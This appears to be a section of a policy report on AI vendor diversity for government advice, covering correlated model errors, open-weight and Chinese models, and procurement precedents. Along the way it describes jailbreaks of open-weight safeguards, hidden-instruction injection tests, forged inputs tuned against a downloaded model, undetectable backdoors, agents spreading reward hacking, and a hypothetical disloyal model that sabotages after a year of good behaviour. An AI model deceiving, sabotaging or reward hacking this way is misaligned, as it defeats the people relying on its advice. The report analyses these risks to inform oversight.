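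*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor experiment with AI models instead of students writing the programs. Twenty-three models working inside five coding tools produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entrance test. In a million test cases, two or more of the 48 failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Among the programs that had any failures, 55 percent of pairs from different tools failed on exactly the same tests, compared with 65 percent of pairs from the same tool. Many of the failing programs used the circle that passes through three points, where the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

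Even so, voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence for the method. But dropping the worst program would have achieved most of that improvement without voting, cutting the average to about 173. That program failed 10,469 tests, more than half of all the failures. Another 27 of the 48 programs never failed, so a buyer who could have identified one of them would have gained nothing from voting.

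| Study | Models | Task | When the combination is right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nogueira and colleagues | 12 | 224 contest problems | Most programs are right | 88% rises to 90% with three and 91% with five |
| Almeida and colleagues | 14 | Three short exercises | Either program is right | Failures up to thousands of times rarer than for an average program |
| Ron and colleagues | 23, in five coding tools | One interceptor specification | Most programs are right | Average failures per million fall from 387 to 131 |

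### What two models can have in common

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an article about using AI to write, protect and attack software, lists six things that two systems can share and that might make their mistakes alike. Using a different vendor removes one of them and part of another. The examples below apply the list to the official's advisers.

| What two systems can share | Example | Does a second vendor change it? |
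|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both learned from the same military histories | Usually not |
| Model lineage | Both descend from one base model or teacher | Partly |
| Training procedure and vendor | The same tuning data and tests shaped both | Yes |
| Tools and context | One platform selects the documents for both | Not by itself |
| Method of checking | Both rely on learned patterns, and neither does a fixed calculation | Not by itself |
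| Standard for a right answer | Both take "attack" to mean a ground invasion | No |

The last two rows suggest alternatives to adding another chatbot. A calculation of how much fuel the rival's trucks have used cannot share a language model's tendencies. Someone who questions the wording of the official's request may catch a mistake that every model would otherwise repeat.

Ghanem also proposes a measure of whether a reviewer is independent of the system it checks. The agency divides the reviewer's miss rate on the system's own mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes that someone else planted. If the reviewer misses 30 percent of the system's mistakes and 15 percent of the planted ones, the ratio is 2, which suggests that the reviewer and the system share blind spots. A ratio of 1 would suggest independence, provided that the planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as the real ones. The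 article's main claim is that AI systems that build, defend and test software will fail together. Ghanem presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured across all three roles.

### A reviewer from another family

An agency could have a second model check the first one's work instead of asking both the same question. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a reviewer should come from a different model family, using 300 real claims, each with a packet of evidence. In the simplest arrangement, one model read the packet and gave a verdict. In a longer procedure, two roles proposed quotations that supported or refuted the claim, and an auditor judged each quotation without seeing what the proposer thought it proved. A program then worked out the verdict or left the claim undecided.

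The researchers used a large Qwen model to make the proposals and tested two auditors, the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma. They looked at claims that the Qwen model had misjudged when working alone. When the procedure reached a verdict on these claims, it was also wrong in 24 of 52 cases (46%) with the Qwen auditor and 32 of 59 (54%) with the Gemma auditor. The difference could be due to chance, but the results give no evidence that an auditor from another model family shares fewer of the proposer's errors.

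When they worked alone as judges, the large Qwen model and Gemma made very similar mistakes. Their similarity was 0.78 on a chance-adjusted scale like that of Goel and colleagues, compared with only 0.52 for the large Qwen model and a smaller one from the same family. Both larger models tended to avoid definite verdicts. For example, one claim named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque, and the evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. The small Qwen model accepted the claim, while the large one and Gemma answered that there was not enough information.

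Pairing a reluctant model with a decisive one brought the largest gain. The large Qwen model alone was right on 156 of the 300 claims. Adding a procedure that could overrule it, with the small Qwen model as auditor, raised the total to 186. But the small model also got 186 right on its own, and 196 when it voted five times with the evidence in different orders. An agency that tested each model separately first could have bought the small one and skipped the procedure.

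Pavlíček and colleagues tested only four open-weight models from three families. They used compressed versions with reasoning switched off, and had developed the prompts on the smallest model. Their main comparison of auditors changes the model family only once, which is enough to show that a new family does not always bring new errors, but not to estimate how often it does.

Their auditor never saw the proposer's conclusion. A ministry should keep its advisers apart in the same way until someone compares their answers, because Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that AI agents can pick up cheating from their teammates.

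### When a weaker adviser is worth adding

A mandate for diverse advisers may add a model that makes unusual mistakes but also makes more of them, which lowers the average accuracy of the advice. That model may still catch errors that the best model misses. Whether adding it is worthwhile depends largely on what happens when the advisers disagree.

In an invented example, two models answer 100 yes-or-no questions. The better model gets 10 wrong. The weaker one gets 25 wrong, but only 3 of those are questions the better model also missed. Their average accuracy is 82.5 percent, well below the better model's 90. They disagree on 29 questions, and the better model is wrong on 7 of those. If analysts investigate each disagreement and settle 90 percent of them correctly, about 3 errors remain from the disagreements. Adding the 3 questions that both models got wrong brings the total to about 6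 errors, down from 10 with the better model alone.

The same purchase does harm if analysts settle only 70 percent of disagreements correctly. They then make almost 9 errors, and the total rises to nearly 12. The best model is right in 22 of the 29 disagreements, or about 76 percent, so analysts who are right less often than that would do better to follow it every time.

The agency could instead add a second strong model that is also wrong on 10 questions but shares 7 of them with the first:

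| Advisers | Disagreements to settle | Errors if analysts settle 90% correctly | Errors if analysts settle 70% correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model alone | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Best model and a weaker, different one | 29 | 5.9 | 11.7 |
| Best model and a strong, similar one | 6 | 7.6 | 8.8 |

The similar model is the safer purchase. It catches fewer errors, but it gives the analysts much less work and fewer chances to make mistakes. The weaker model is better only if the analysts are right in at least 83 percent of disagreements. A ministry could estimate that percentage by testing its analysts on past disagreements whose outcomes are known.

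A weak adviser does more harm when answers are combined by majority vote. Suppose the agency buys the weaker model and a third one much like it, also wrong on 25 questions and sharing 3 of the best model's mistakes. The two weak models share 15 mistakes, and all three models are wrong on the same 2 questions. A majority vote corrects 6 of the best model's errors but overrules it on 13 questions it had right, so total errors rise from 10 to 17. Chen's trios lost accuracy on average for the same reason.

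A mandate that sets a high minimum accuracy for every adviser would exclude the weaker model even where good analysts could use it to remove four in ten errors. Requiring a majority vote could let the weaker models outvote the best one. It would be more sensible to require a named person to settle each disagreement, and to test how well that person does it.

That person also has to judge independently of the models. Ghanem argues that reviewers who see an AI's answer before forming a view are no longer independent of it, and cites research in which people relied less on AI when they had to commit to an answer first. The official should therefore write down her estimate of the chance of an attack before reading any of the three replies.

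## What open-weight models add

Open-weight models give a government more developers to choose from and copies that no supplier can take back. The best of them are several months behind the leading closed models, and some of the strongest come from Chinese companies that American rules largely exclude. The official with troops near her border would need open-weight models to make different mistakes from closed ones, but there is little evidence that they do.

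### Who publishes strong models

Amazon (2026) released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December and compared it with seven other open-weight models and five closed ones, whose developers do not release the weights. One test used software tasks from Amazon's own businesses that Amazon had kept out of training. The table lists this test alongside DeepSWE, a public coding test, and GDPval-AA, a test of professional work.

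| Model | Developer | Amazon's private coding test | DeepSWE | GDPval-AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 65.4 | 74.2 | 86.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 58.6 | 77.9 | 89.0 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines (US) | 51.3 | 67.3 | 88.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | 44.3 | 69.5 | 87.4 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France) | 39.4 | 59.1 | 86.7 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta (US) | 28.1 | 56.6 | 86.3 |
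| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia (US) | 4.1 | 3.7 | 78.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Anthropic (US) | 85.3 | 71.3 | 90.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | OpenAI (US) | 80.8 | 71.2 | 87.5 |

On the private test, Ergo scored 20 points below Claude Opus 5.5 but above GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI's previous generation that scored 55.3. However, the tasks came from inside Amazon and may suit its model. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on eight of the nine public tests in Amazon's comparison. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reported 65.7 percent on one of those tests, and Amazon, a competitor, measured 63.3, so Moonshot's claim holds up fairly well.

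New models arrive quickly. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, counted three within five days in July: the original Inkling, Kimi K3 and a preview of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Reflection, the American start-up that made an agreement with the Pentagon in May, has no model in Amazon's comparison.

An American agency that rules out Chinese models can still add Amazon, Thinking Machines, Meta, Nvidia and perhaps Mistral to the three or four frontier developers it already had, roughly doubling the number to choose from. But if the agency required a score of even 50% on Amazon's private test, Amazon and Thinking Machines would be the only additions to qualify.

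### How far behind they are

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer on cyber tasks. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 performs at the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier.

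Government testers report similar delays. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Commerce Department, judged GLM-5.2, released in June, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). It estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, trailed the US frontier by eight months (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). Britain's AI Security Institute put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. CAISI's DeepSeek figures suggested that the gap between US and Chinese models was widening, but The Decoder objected that independent measurements showed it roughly constant and that CAISI probably has a political agenda.

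The estimate also depends on whether developers could have seen the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. On a public test of graduate-level science it scored 91.4 percent, close to GPT-5.5's 95.5, but on a private software test it scored 41.7 to GPT-5.5's 78.0. Some developers may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or by accident. The private tests may also be harder, which leaves more room for a gap. Either way, a ministry's own questions are private, so it should expect the longer lag.

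The gap seems largest on long tasks. In July the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the most capable American models got to 28.5. On GDPval-AA there is hardly any gap. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which holds the record on Epoch's index, scored 84.4 there, below six of the open-weight models in the table, so the test may no longer separate strong models from each other.

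A model half a year behind the frontier may be good enough to give a second opinion. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. The value of such a model, as with any weaker adviser, depends on how well the official's analysts settle the disagreements it causes.

### What a downloaded copy changes

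Open-weight models help most with continuity of service. A ministry in Ottawa with a copy of Ergo on its own machines could keep using it even if the US government restricted foreign access or Amazon left the AI business. The ministry could also change hosts without changing models, because any company with the hardware can run the same weights.

Holding a copy takes a lot of hardware, however. CAISI ran GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, at one byte per parameter. The weights alone take up 753 gigabytes and require six Nvidia H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each. At the same precision, Ergo would need eight chips for its 1.1 trillion parameters, a count reported in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), and Kimi K3 would need about twenty for its 2.8 trillion. These are minimums, since a working system needs more memory to read documents and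 serve many users.

Buyers of open-weight models still depend on the same few chip designers. CAISI downloaded the weights but ran them on Nvidia chips in cloud-based servers. Amazon has tuned Ergo for its own chips, and TechCrunch, quoted by Slashdot, found it a little unclear how easy it would initially be to run the model elsewhere. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that the fastest version runs only on Amazon's hardware, in a limited preview. An agency that already gets Claude from Amazon's cloud gains very little continuity by renting Ergo there too.

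A downloaded model also falls further behind the best models over time. If it is six months behind when the ministry downloads it, it will be eighteen months behind a year later, assuming progress continues at the same pace. The developer can stop publishing new weights, although it can't withdraw the old ones.

Open-weight models improve protection against tampering in some ways. The supplier of a closed model can alter it at every update, which was part of the D.C. Circuit majority's worry about Claude, but it cannot alter a frozen copy that the ministry holds. The ministry can test that copy for months without the developer knowing what it asked. Its engineers can also examine the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, which a customer of a closed model normally never sees. But nobody can yet reliably detect a hidden loyalty from those numbers, and a backdoor already in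 the weights at download will stay there. The ministry also cannot assume that someone else has checked the model. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that White House officials said in August that the government would review closed models for security risks but not open ones for now.

The rival government can download the model too. It could then feed forged reports to its own copy until it found one that made the model falsely detect an invasion or miss a real one, and plant that report where the official's analysts would find it. With a closed model, it would have to test the forgeries through the developer's service, and the developer might notice. The ministry can make this harder by not revealing which model it uses.

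Retraining lets the buyer adapt the model to its own archives, but it also lets the buyer remove refusals. CAISI notes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust they are. This helps an official who needs an answer about a weapon, but it also helps the small group that Forethought worries about, who could train a government's copy to obey them, with no company in a position to object. Criminals have the weights too. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the British and American testers similarly found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

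Having the weights doesn't by itself protect against plain error, but it makes the necessary measurements easier. A frozen model can't have learned about anything that happened after the download, so the ministry can test it against real events for years, knowing that it hasn't memorized the outcomes. The ministry could also try splitting an archive of past crises between two models without asking any supplier for permission.

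### Shared ancestors

Developers can easily build on an open-weight model by fine-tuning its weights or by distillation, in which a new model learns from the original's answers. This makes it easy to mistake several versions of one model for several different models.

Some models have names that show they are related, and few buyers would count such models as independent advisers. Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3. According to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026), GLM-5.3 has the same design as GLM-5.2 and went through more extensive post-training.

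Contractors' products are harder to judge. ACT, a trade association for small technology companies, told GSA that its members can't afford to train a language model from scratch, so they adapt open-weight models for specialised fields (ACT 2026). A ministry could therefore buy a logistics model, an intelligence model and a diplomatic model from three contractors and end up with three versions of Kimi or Ergo. All three would probably share any of the base model's blind spots that the contractors' own data don't correct.

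Distillation can pass on mistakes because the student model is trained to imitate the teacher model's answers, right or wrong. Developers can discard wrong answers where a program can check them, as in mathematics and coding. They can't check a teacher's judgement of a military exercise this way, so errors of judgement are more likely to get through. Companies behind the frontier have the strongest reason to distil, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists distillation as one way Chinese and open-model companies might compete with the leaders.

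Developers can also combine the two methods. In January 2025 DeepSeek released six small models made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on answers from its own R1. A buyer who chose one of the Llama versions and an ordinary Llama model would have had two brands of model with the same base.

Kim and colleagues found more shared errors among models with the same architecture, while Fortuna and Bertalanič detected no effect of model family. Common ancestry is therefore a good reason to suspect that models share errors, but a lack of it is only weak evidence that they don't.

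When two models' weights can be downloaded, an engineer can compare them and often see that the models started from the same base, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. Distillation trains one model on text produced by another, so it leaves no such trace. To learn of it, the buyer has to rely on the developer's word or on a pattern of shared mistakes.

The few results covering both open and closed models are mixed. The open-weight GPT-OSS combined well with a closed Gemini model in Nogueira and colleagues' coding experiment, but Chen's 67 models included both kinds and still had failures common to all of them. Neither study was designed to measure the difference between open and closed models, and neither supports treating "open" as a sign of independent errors. An agency choosing a companion for Claude would do better to collect a few hundred questions with known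 answers, find the ones Claude gets wrong, and see which candidate gets the most of those right without adding too many errors of its own.

### The case for and against Chinese models

For an office that wants a different view, a model from a Chinese laboratory, such as Kimi, seems a natural choice because its developer uses other sources, answers to another government and has different customers. Kimi is also among the strongest models, so it would be the best second adviser on the market if those differences led it to make different mistakes.

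So far the measurements don't support this. Kimi K2.5's forecasts and some of DeepSeek-V3's prose closely resembled those of American models. These are only two cases, both with older models, but they suggest that a Chinese developer's model can produce output much like an American model's. Shared training text and distillation are possible explanations.

Chinese models clearly do differ from American ones on subjects where the Chinese Communist Party promotes its own narratives. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as American models. This difference is worse than useless to an official whose border crisis involves China, because the errors would tend to favour China's side. It would matter much less if she wanted a forecast of Argentina's wheat harvest.

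The same evaluation found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on American frontier models. Newer Chinese models look more secure. Publicly available attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests, which hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as closed American models. The July assessment did not test for political bias.

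CAISI isn't a neutral observer. It has since become CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its duties looking for backdoors in adversaries' systems and helping to secure American dominance of international standards. Still, it published both favourable and unfavourable results about GLM-5.2, and its estimate of the lag is close to the British institute's.

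American rules mostly keep American agencies from using Chinese open-weight models. The Pentagon has banned DeepSeek, and the June draft of GSA's clause, as ACT describes it, barred core models from any developer subject to an adversary government's influence. The final clause's looser terms for fully open models probably don't help Moonshot and Z.ai.

Someone who wants to use a Chinese model anyway can reply that an official doesn't have to trust an adviser to learn from comparing its answers with those of other advisers. She could run the model on a computer with no network connection, give it no tools, and let only its written answer out of the room. The model then couldn't send anything to Beijing or damage other systems, and could do harm only by giving a misleading answer. CAISI already does part of this when it runs downloaded models on its own servers instead of using the developers'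 services.

That still leaves some room for harm, and how much depends on how the official uses the answers. Agreement from an untrusted model should not make her more confident, because a disloyal model could deliberately agree with a mistake. When it disagrees, she should recheck the evidence. Suppose her trusted adviser is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the Chinese model maliciously contradicts every answer. If her analysts settle 90 percent of the disputes correctly, she ends up with 10 errors, as before, and a lot of wasted work. If they settle only 70 percent correctly, she ends up with 30 errors. A subtler disloyal model would behave well for a year, then start a false dispute on the day when delay would do the most harm.

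The argument for a quarantined model is therefore reasonable for offices with good analysts and time to think, and on subjects where China has no particular interest. It is weak in a fast crisis with China itself. It also assumes that staff will keep treating the model as untrusted after it has been right fifty times in a row, which people are not very good at. There is little evidence that Chinese models make usefully different mistakes, so an American agency probably loses less by excluding them than the dilemma suggests. It loses more in continuity, but it can rely on Ergo for that.

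### Developers who never sign a contract

Domestic open-weight models raise a different legal problem. Unlike a company that sells Claude to an agency, which signs a contract and accepts duties, a company that posts weights on a public website may never learn that an agency is using them.

The June draft of GSA's clause required the contractor to pass certain duties on to the other companies in its supply chain, a practice called "flowdown". These companies included the "LLM Developer", defined as any party that trains or publishes a language model. ACT pointed out that this could include someone who had merely released a model that a contractor later used. Such publishers usually offer their work "as is" and disclaim responsibility for it, so the contractor has no way to impose those duties on them.

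GSA received more than 75 comments, and large companies objected to duties on both model publishers and the platforms that run their models. Will reports that Nvidia objected to putting duties on a publisher that might never receive government data, calling it "the opposite of the safeguarding outcome GSA intends". Palantir, whose platform runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it doesn't control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. PSC, the contractors' association, described the flowdown duties for open-weight developers as unworkable.

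ACT saw another obstacle in the draft's ban on building partisan judgments into a model. A contractor that adapts someone else's weights can't know why the original developer chose its training data, so it couldn't certify that the choice wasn't ideological. ACT also warned that the exemption for common commercial products might cover something as well known as ChatGPT but not a small company's specialised model. Together, these terms would have pushed agencies towards "a small number of large, closed commercial models", in ACT's words, which is the opposite of what a diversity mandate needs.

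All of these commenters have a commercial interest. Nvidia makes Nemotron and the chips that run other companies' models, and ACT's members build on open weights. In July Nvidia and more than 230 other companies had signed a letter arguing that open models protect users from lock-in, and the signatories included OpenAI and Google, whose main models are closed. But the practical objection is hard to answer. A duty that nobody can accept doesn't protect any data, and a cautious contracting officer will choose a supplier that can sign.

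GSA's final clause dropped the ban on partisan judgments, which removes much of the difficulty over certification. For the rest, it makes sense to hold whoever runs the model responsible. A host can promise to protect the agency's data, keep the version fixed and give notice before changing it, but it can't promise anything about how Moonshot or Amazon trained the weights, so the agency has to test the weights itself. ACT's proposal comes close to this approach, since it would exempt only open-weight developers that don't host a service.

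The Pentagon is freer to make its own arrangements, and its agreements in May included Nvidia and Reflection, both of which back open-weight models. Officials defended the agreements in general as a way to prevent lock-in and avoid relying on any one partner. A model the department holds itself serves both aims better than another subscription would, because no supplier can repeat Anthropic's refusal once the weights are on a classified server. But Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 4.1 percent on Amazon's coding test, so the department may be reluctant to take advice from its most dependable supplier.

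## What happened when buyers required a second supplier or a different design

A large buyer can usually get a second supplier for an existing product. A second design is harder to get because somebody has to pay to develop it, and the American military has spent billions of dollars trying. The precedents below come from chips, fighter engines, cloud computing and nuclear reactors, so they are evidence about how buyers and suppliers behave, not about how language models fail.

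### Two factories, one chip

In the early chip industry, large customers often refused to buy a chip in volume unless a second company made it too. *Intel Setting the Stage*, from Abort Retry Fail, explains that manufacturing was difficult and customers feared that trouble at one factory would halt their own production. Suppliers often needed a second source to win government contracts, according to Microprocessor Report (2009). When IBM chose Intel's 8088 processor in 1980 for its entry into small computers, it insisted on having more than one supplier for the chip. Nearly every other chip on the computer's main board already had at least two makers, according to *Intel 8088s and non-Intel non-clones*. Intel met such demands by licensing its designs to AMD, Fujitsu, Harris and others.

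The licences protected IBM's supply, because AMD could have kept making the chips if a fire had closed Intel's factory. But AMD's copies would have contained any mistake Intel's engineers made in how the chip multiplied two numbers. Similarly, a government that buys one AI model through two clouds can still use the model if one cloud fails, but it will get the same model's errors through both.

Customers lost this power over Intel in 1986, when it ended these partnerships and became the only supplier of its next processor, the 386. A buyer can insist on a second source only while the supplier badly needs the sale. IBM was the largest computer company in the world when it made its demand. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI developers were very small compared with Anthropic's current revenue, so threatening to withhold such a contract would put much less pressure on a developer like Anthropic.

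### Two engines for one fighter

The US Air Force went further and bought engines of two different designs. Its F-15 and F-16 fighters first used Pratt & Whitney's F100. Rodriguez's *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was* describes serious problems soon after the F100 entered service in 1974. The engine wore out very quickly, and it could stall in a way that forced the pilot to shut it down and restart it in flight. With money from Congress, General Electric developed a rival engine, the F110. In the 1980s the Air Force began dividing its orders between the two companies through annual competitions.

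If a fault had grounded every fighter with F100 engines, the Air Force could still have flown those with F110s. But no fighter carried both, so a pilot whose F100 stalled could not switch to the other design. Splitting purchases limited how much of the fleet one fault could disable, and Forethought wants the same protection for autonomous weapons. Splitting purchases would do less for advice, because an official whose ministry used only one of the government's two models would still get no second opinion.

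The Congressional Research Service (2006) put the cost at more than $376 million to develop the competing F110 engine and $600 million to make the older F100 more durable and reliable. Supporters believe the competition produced better engines on better terms for less money than buying from one company would have. Ferreiro, in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109*, also credits it with significant savings. Critics quoted by the research service reply that there is "no evidence that the F-16 engine competition saved money". Nobody can settle this from the bills, because the Air Force never found out what a single supplier would have charged.

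Congress tried to repeat the experiment with the F-35. In 1996 it directed the Pentagon to provide for "adequate engine competition", and General Electric and Rolls-Royce developed the F136 as an alternative to Pratt & Whitney's F135. The Pentagon stopped requesting money for the second engine starting with its 2007 budget. According to GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter*, defence officials believed that the operational risk of relying on one supplier was low and did not justify the extra cost of a second engine. Congress kept funding it, and Gertler (2011), in *F-35 Alternate Engine Program*, put total congressional spending on the engine at about $2.5 billion through fiscal year 2009.

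In February 2010 the Pentagon projected that the second engine would need another $2.9 billion through 2016, and argued that competition was unlikely to save enough to justify the expense. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, replied that the projection was less precise than a full cost estimate and that the cost could be lower if two key assumptions changed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Maintains Value in Alternate Engine* reported that a senior GAO analyst told Congress that savings over the engine's life "may reasonably be expected" to repay the investment. Ash Carter, who ran Pentagon purchasing, said the department had been unable to substantiate those savings.

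The dispute was hard to resolve because a modest difference in assumptions could reverse the answer. If the two companies had competed for $29 billion of work, an invented figure, a 10 percent price cut would have repaid the $2.9 billion, ignoring interest, but a 5 percent cut would have recovered only half of it. Rodriguez reports that independent studies found the break-even point uncertain but also listed benefits beyond money, such as a readier fleet and more responsive contractors. According to a later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program*, Congress stopped funding the alternate engine in 2011 and its makers ended development that December, which left the military with one engine for the F-35 after fifteen years.

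A new frontier model would cost a government much more than the $2.5 billion that Congress spent on the F136. That sum would cover about three weeks of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Paying a developer to adapt an existing model to a different archive is more realistic, but the adapted model would keep most of the original's blind spots. The engine dispute is also a reason not to promise savings. A ministry that justifies a second adviser by lower prices may lose that adviser in the next tight budget, even if the adviser has been catching errors.

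### Four clouds and an unknown division of work

The Pentagon planned to give its main cloud-computing contract, JEDI, to a single company. It abandoned the contract, worth up to $10 billion, after lawsuits and allegations of political interference, according to Defense News' *Orders flooding in on Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract* (2023). In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for the successor, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, worth up to $9 billion. All four already sold cloud computing, so the new contract created no new supplier. But it gave military offices a choice, and it probably left fewer large losing bidders with a reason to sue.

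The Pentagon's JWCC cloud contract guaranteed each company only $100,000 (Fierce Network, *Pentagon's JWCC task orders top half a billion dollars*). The first orders were equal, at up to $3.8 million per company (Defense Daily, *DISA Awards Initial Task Orders Under $9 Billion Enterprise Cloud Program*). Together they came to at most $15.2 million, less than 1 percent of the $2.7 billion in orders the Pentagon had placed by 2025. The official who announced that total at a conference broke it down by classification level but not by company (MeriTalk, 2025).

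Other announcements give little more detail. The Department of the Navy has placed orders with all four companies. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon, Microsoft Cloud Services Orders Withstand G2's Protests* (2026) describes two orders to move a naval command's systems, $76 million for Amazon and $65 million for Microsoft, both awarded without competition. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index for the four companies' orders could be anywhere from 2,500, if their shares are equal, to almost 10,000, if one company has nearly everything. An outsider who knows only that the Pentagon has four cloud suppliers can't tell whether it depends on one of them.

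Using several clouds also takes work. Of the 24 federal agencies GAO interviewed about buying cloud services, 11 reported technical difficulties with using several vendors, such as making their systems work together, and 15 had trouble obtaining authorised services. An agency that signs several AI contracts without paying for this work will probably use whichever model it connected first.

### How nuclear regulators judge differences

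Nuclear regulators have worked for decades on a problem similar to the official's. A reactor's protection system has to detect danger and shut the reactor down, but one software error could cause several identical computers to miss the same danger. Preckshot's 1994 manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, divides diversity into six kinds. The last column below is this report's suggestion of what each kind could mean for the official.

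| Kind | Example in a reactor | Possible counterpart in AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Analogue and digital circuits | A language model and a fixed calculation of fuel supplies |
| Equipment | Processors with different architectures | Models on different chips, which would barely affect their answers |
| Function | Inserting control rods and injecting boron | Asking whether the rival wants to attack and whether it could |
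| Human | Separate companies or design teams | Separate developers |
| Signal | Measurements of pressure and of neutrons | Satellite photographs and intercepted messages |
| Software | Different algorithms and program logic | Different training data and methods |

Signal diversity is the only kind here that directly protects the official from a doctored report, because a photograph might expose the forgery.

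Preckshot also ranked the choices within each kind of diversity. For equipment, two fundamentally different designs from one manufacturer rank above the same design from two manufacturers. The manual warns that in extreme cases two suppliers may relabel and sell the same circuit board from one factory. It cites Knight and Leveson's experiment as sparse evidence that separate programmers too often make similar mistakes. Preckshot notes that hiring an inexperienced company may guarantee diversity but also many basic errors.

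Under the manual, analysts divide the protection system into blocks, assume that all blocks of one design fail together, and check whether anything else would keep the plant within its radiation limits. They do not have to predict how likely such a common-mode failure is. A ministry could do the same exercise by assuming that all its AI advisers wrongly report an attack, then asking who or what would stop the mobilisation.

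Preckshot did not specify how much diversity was enough, and reactor owners responded cautiously. According to the NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010), they typically concluded that, of the kinds of diversity, using different people left the least doubt about regulatory approval. Requiring a minimum number of AI vendors could appeal to ministries for the same reason, since it is easy to document.

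The 2010 guidance offers three ready-made strategies: combining different technologies, such as the computer-based and analogue systems at Britain's Sizewell plant; different kinds of digital hardware; or different processors of the same general kind. Reviewers must also check for a shared heritage, such as common parts, design methods or staff, that would make the systems less different than they appear.

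An appendix turns these judgements into a score. Each choice has a weight based on Preckshot's ranking, and each kind of diversity has a weight based on how often 15 existing strategies used it. Multiplying the two weights by 100 gives the points for a choice:

- A second factory making the same design earns 0.2 × 0.25 × 100, or 5 points.
- A fundamentally different technology earns 0.5 × 1.0 × 100, or 50 points.

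The 15 strategies averaged 271 points. Hiring a separate company to do the design can add about 48 points, almost as many as changing the technology. That looks generous given Knight and Leveson's result. The weights are based on engineers' past choices, not on how often the resulting systems failed together. The NRC therefore writes in *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) that the method "has not been benchmarked" and should not be the only justification for a design.

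Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, told the commissioners that there was too little experience to estimate the probability of these failures with confidence. He proposed letting owners use adequate measures other than diversity, and the commission approved an amended version in 2023. His proposal kept the requirement for separate displays and manual controls in the main control room, so that operators can still act if the digital system fails. The official would similarly need some evidence that reaches her without passing through any of the models.

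AI advisers are easier to test than reactor protection systems in one respect. A ministry can put thousands of questions to three models in a day and count how often they fail on the same ones, though few of those questions can be about real invasions.

### Three ways to write a mandate

These precedents suggest that a diversity mandate for AI advice could require a minimum number of vendors, models with different origins, or a low measured rate of joint failure. The comparison of these rules is this report's own.

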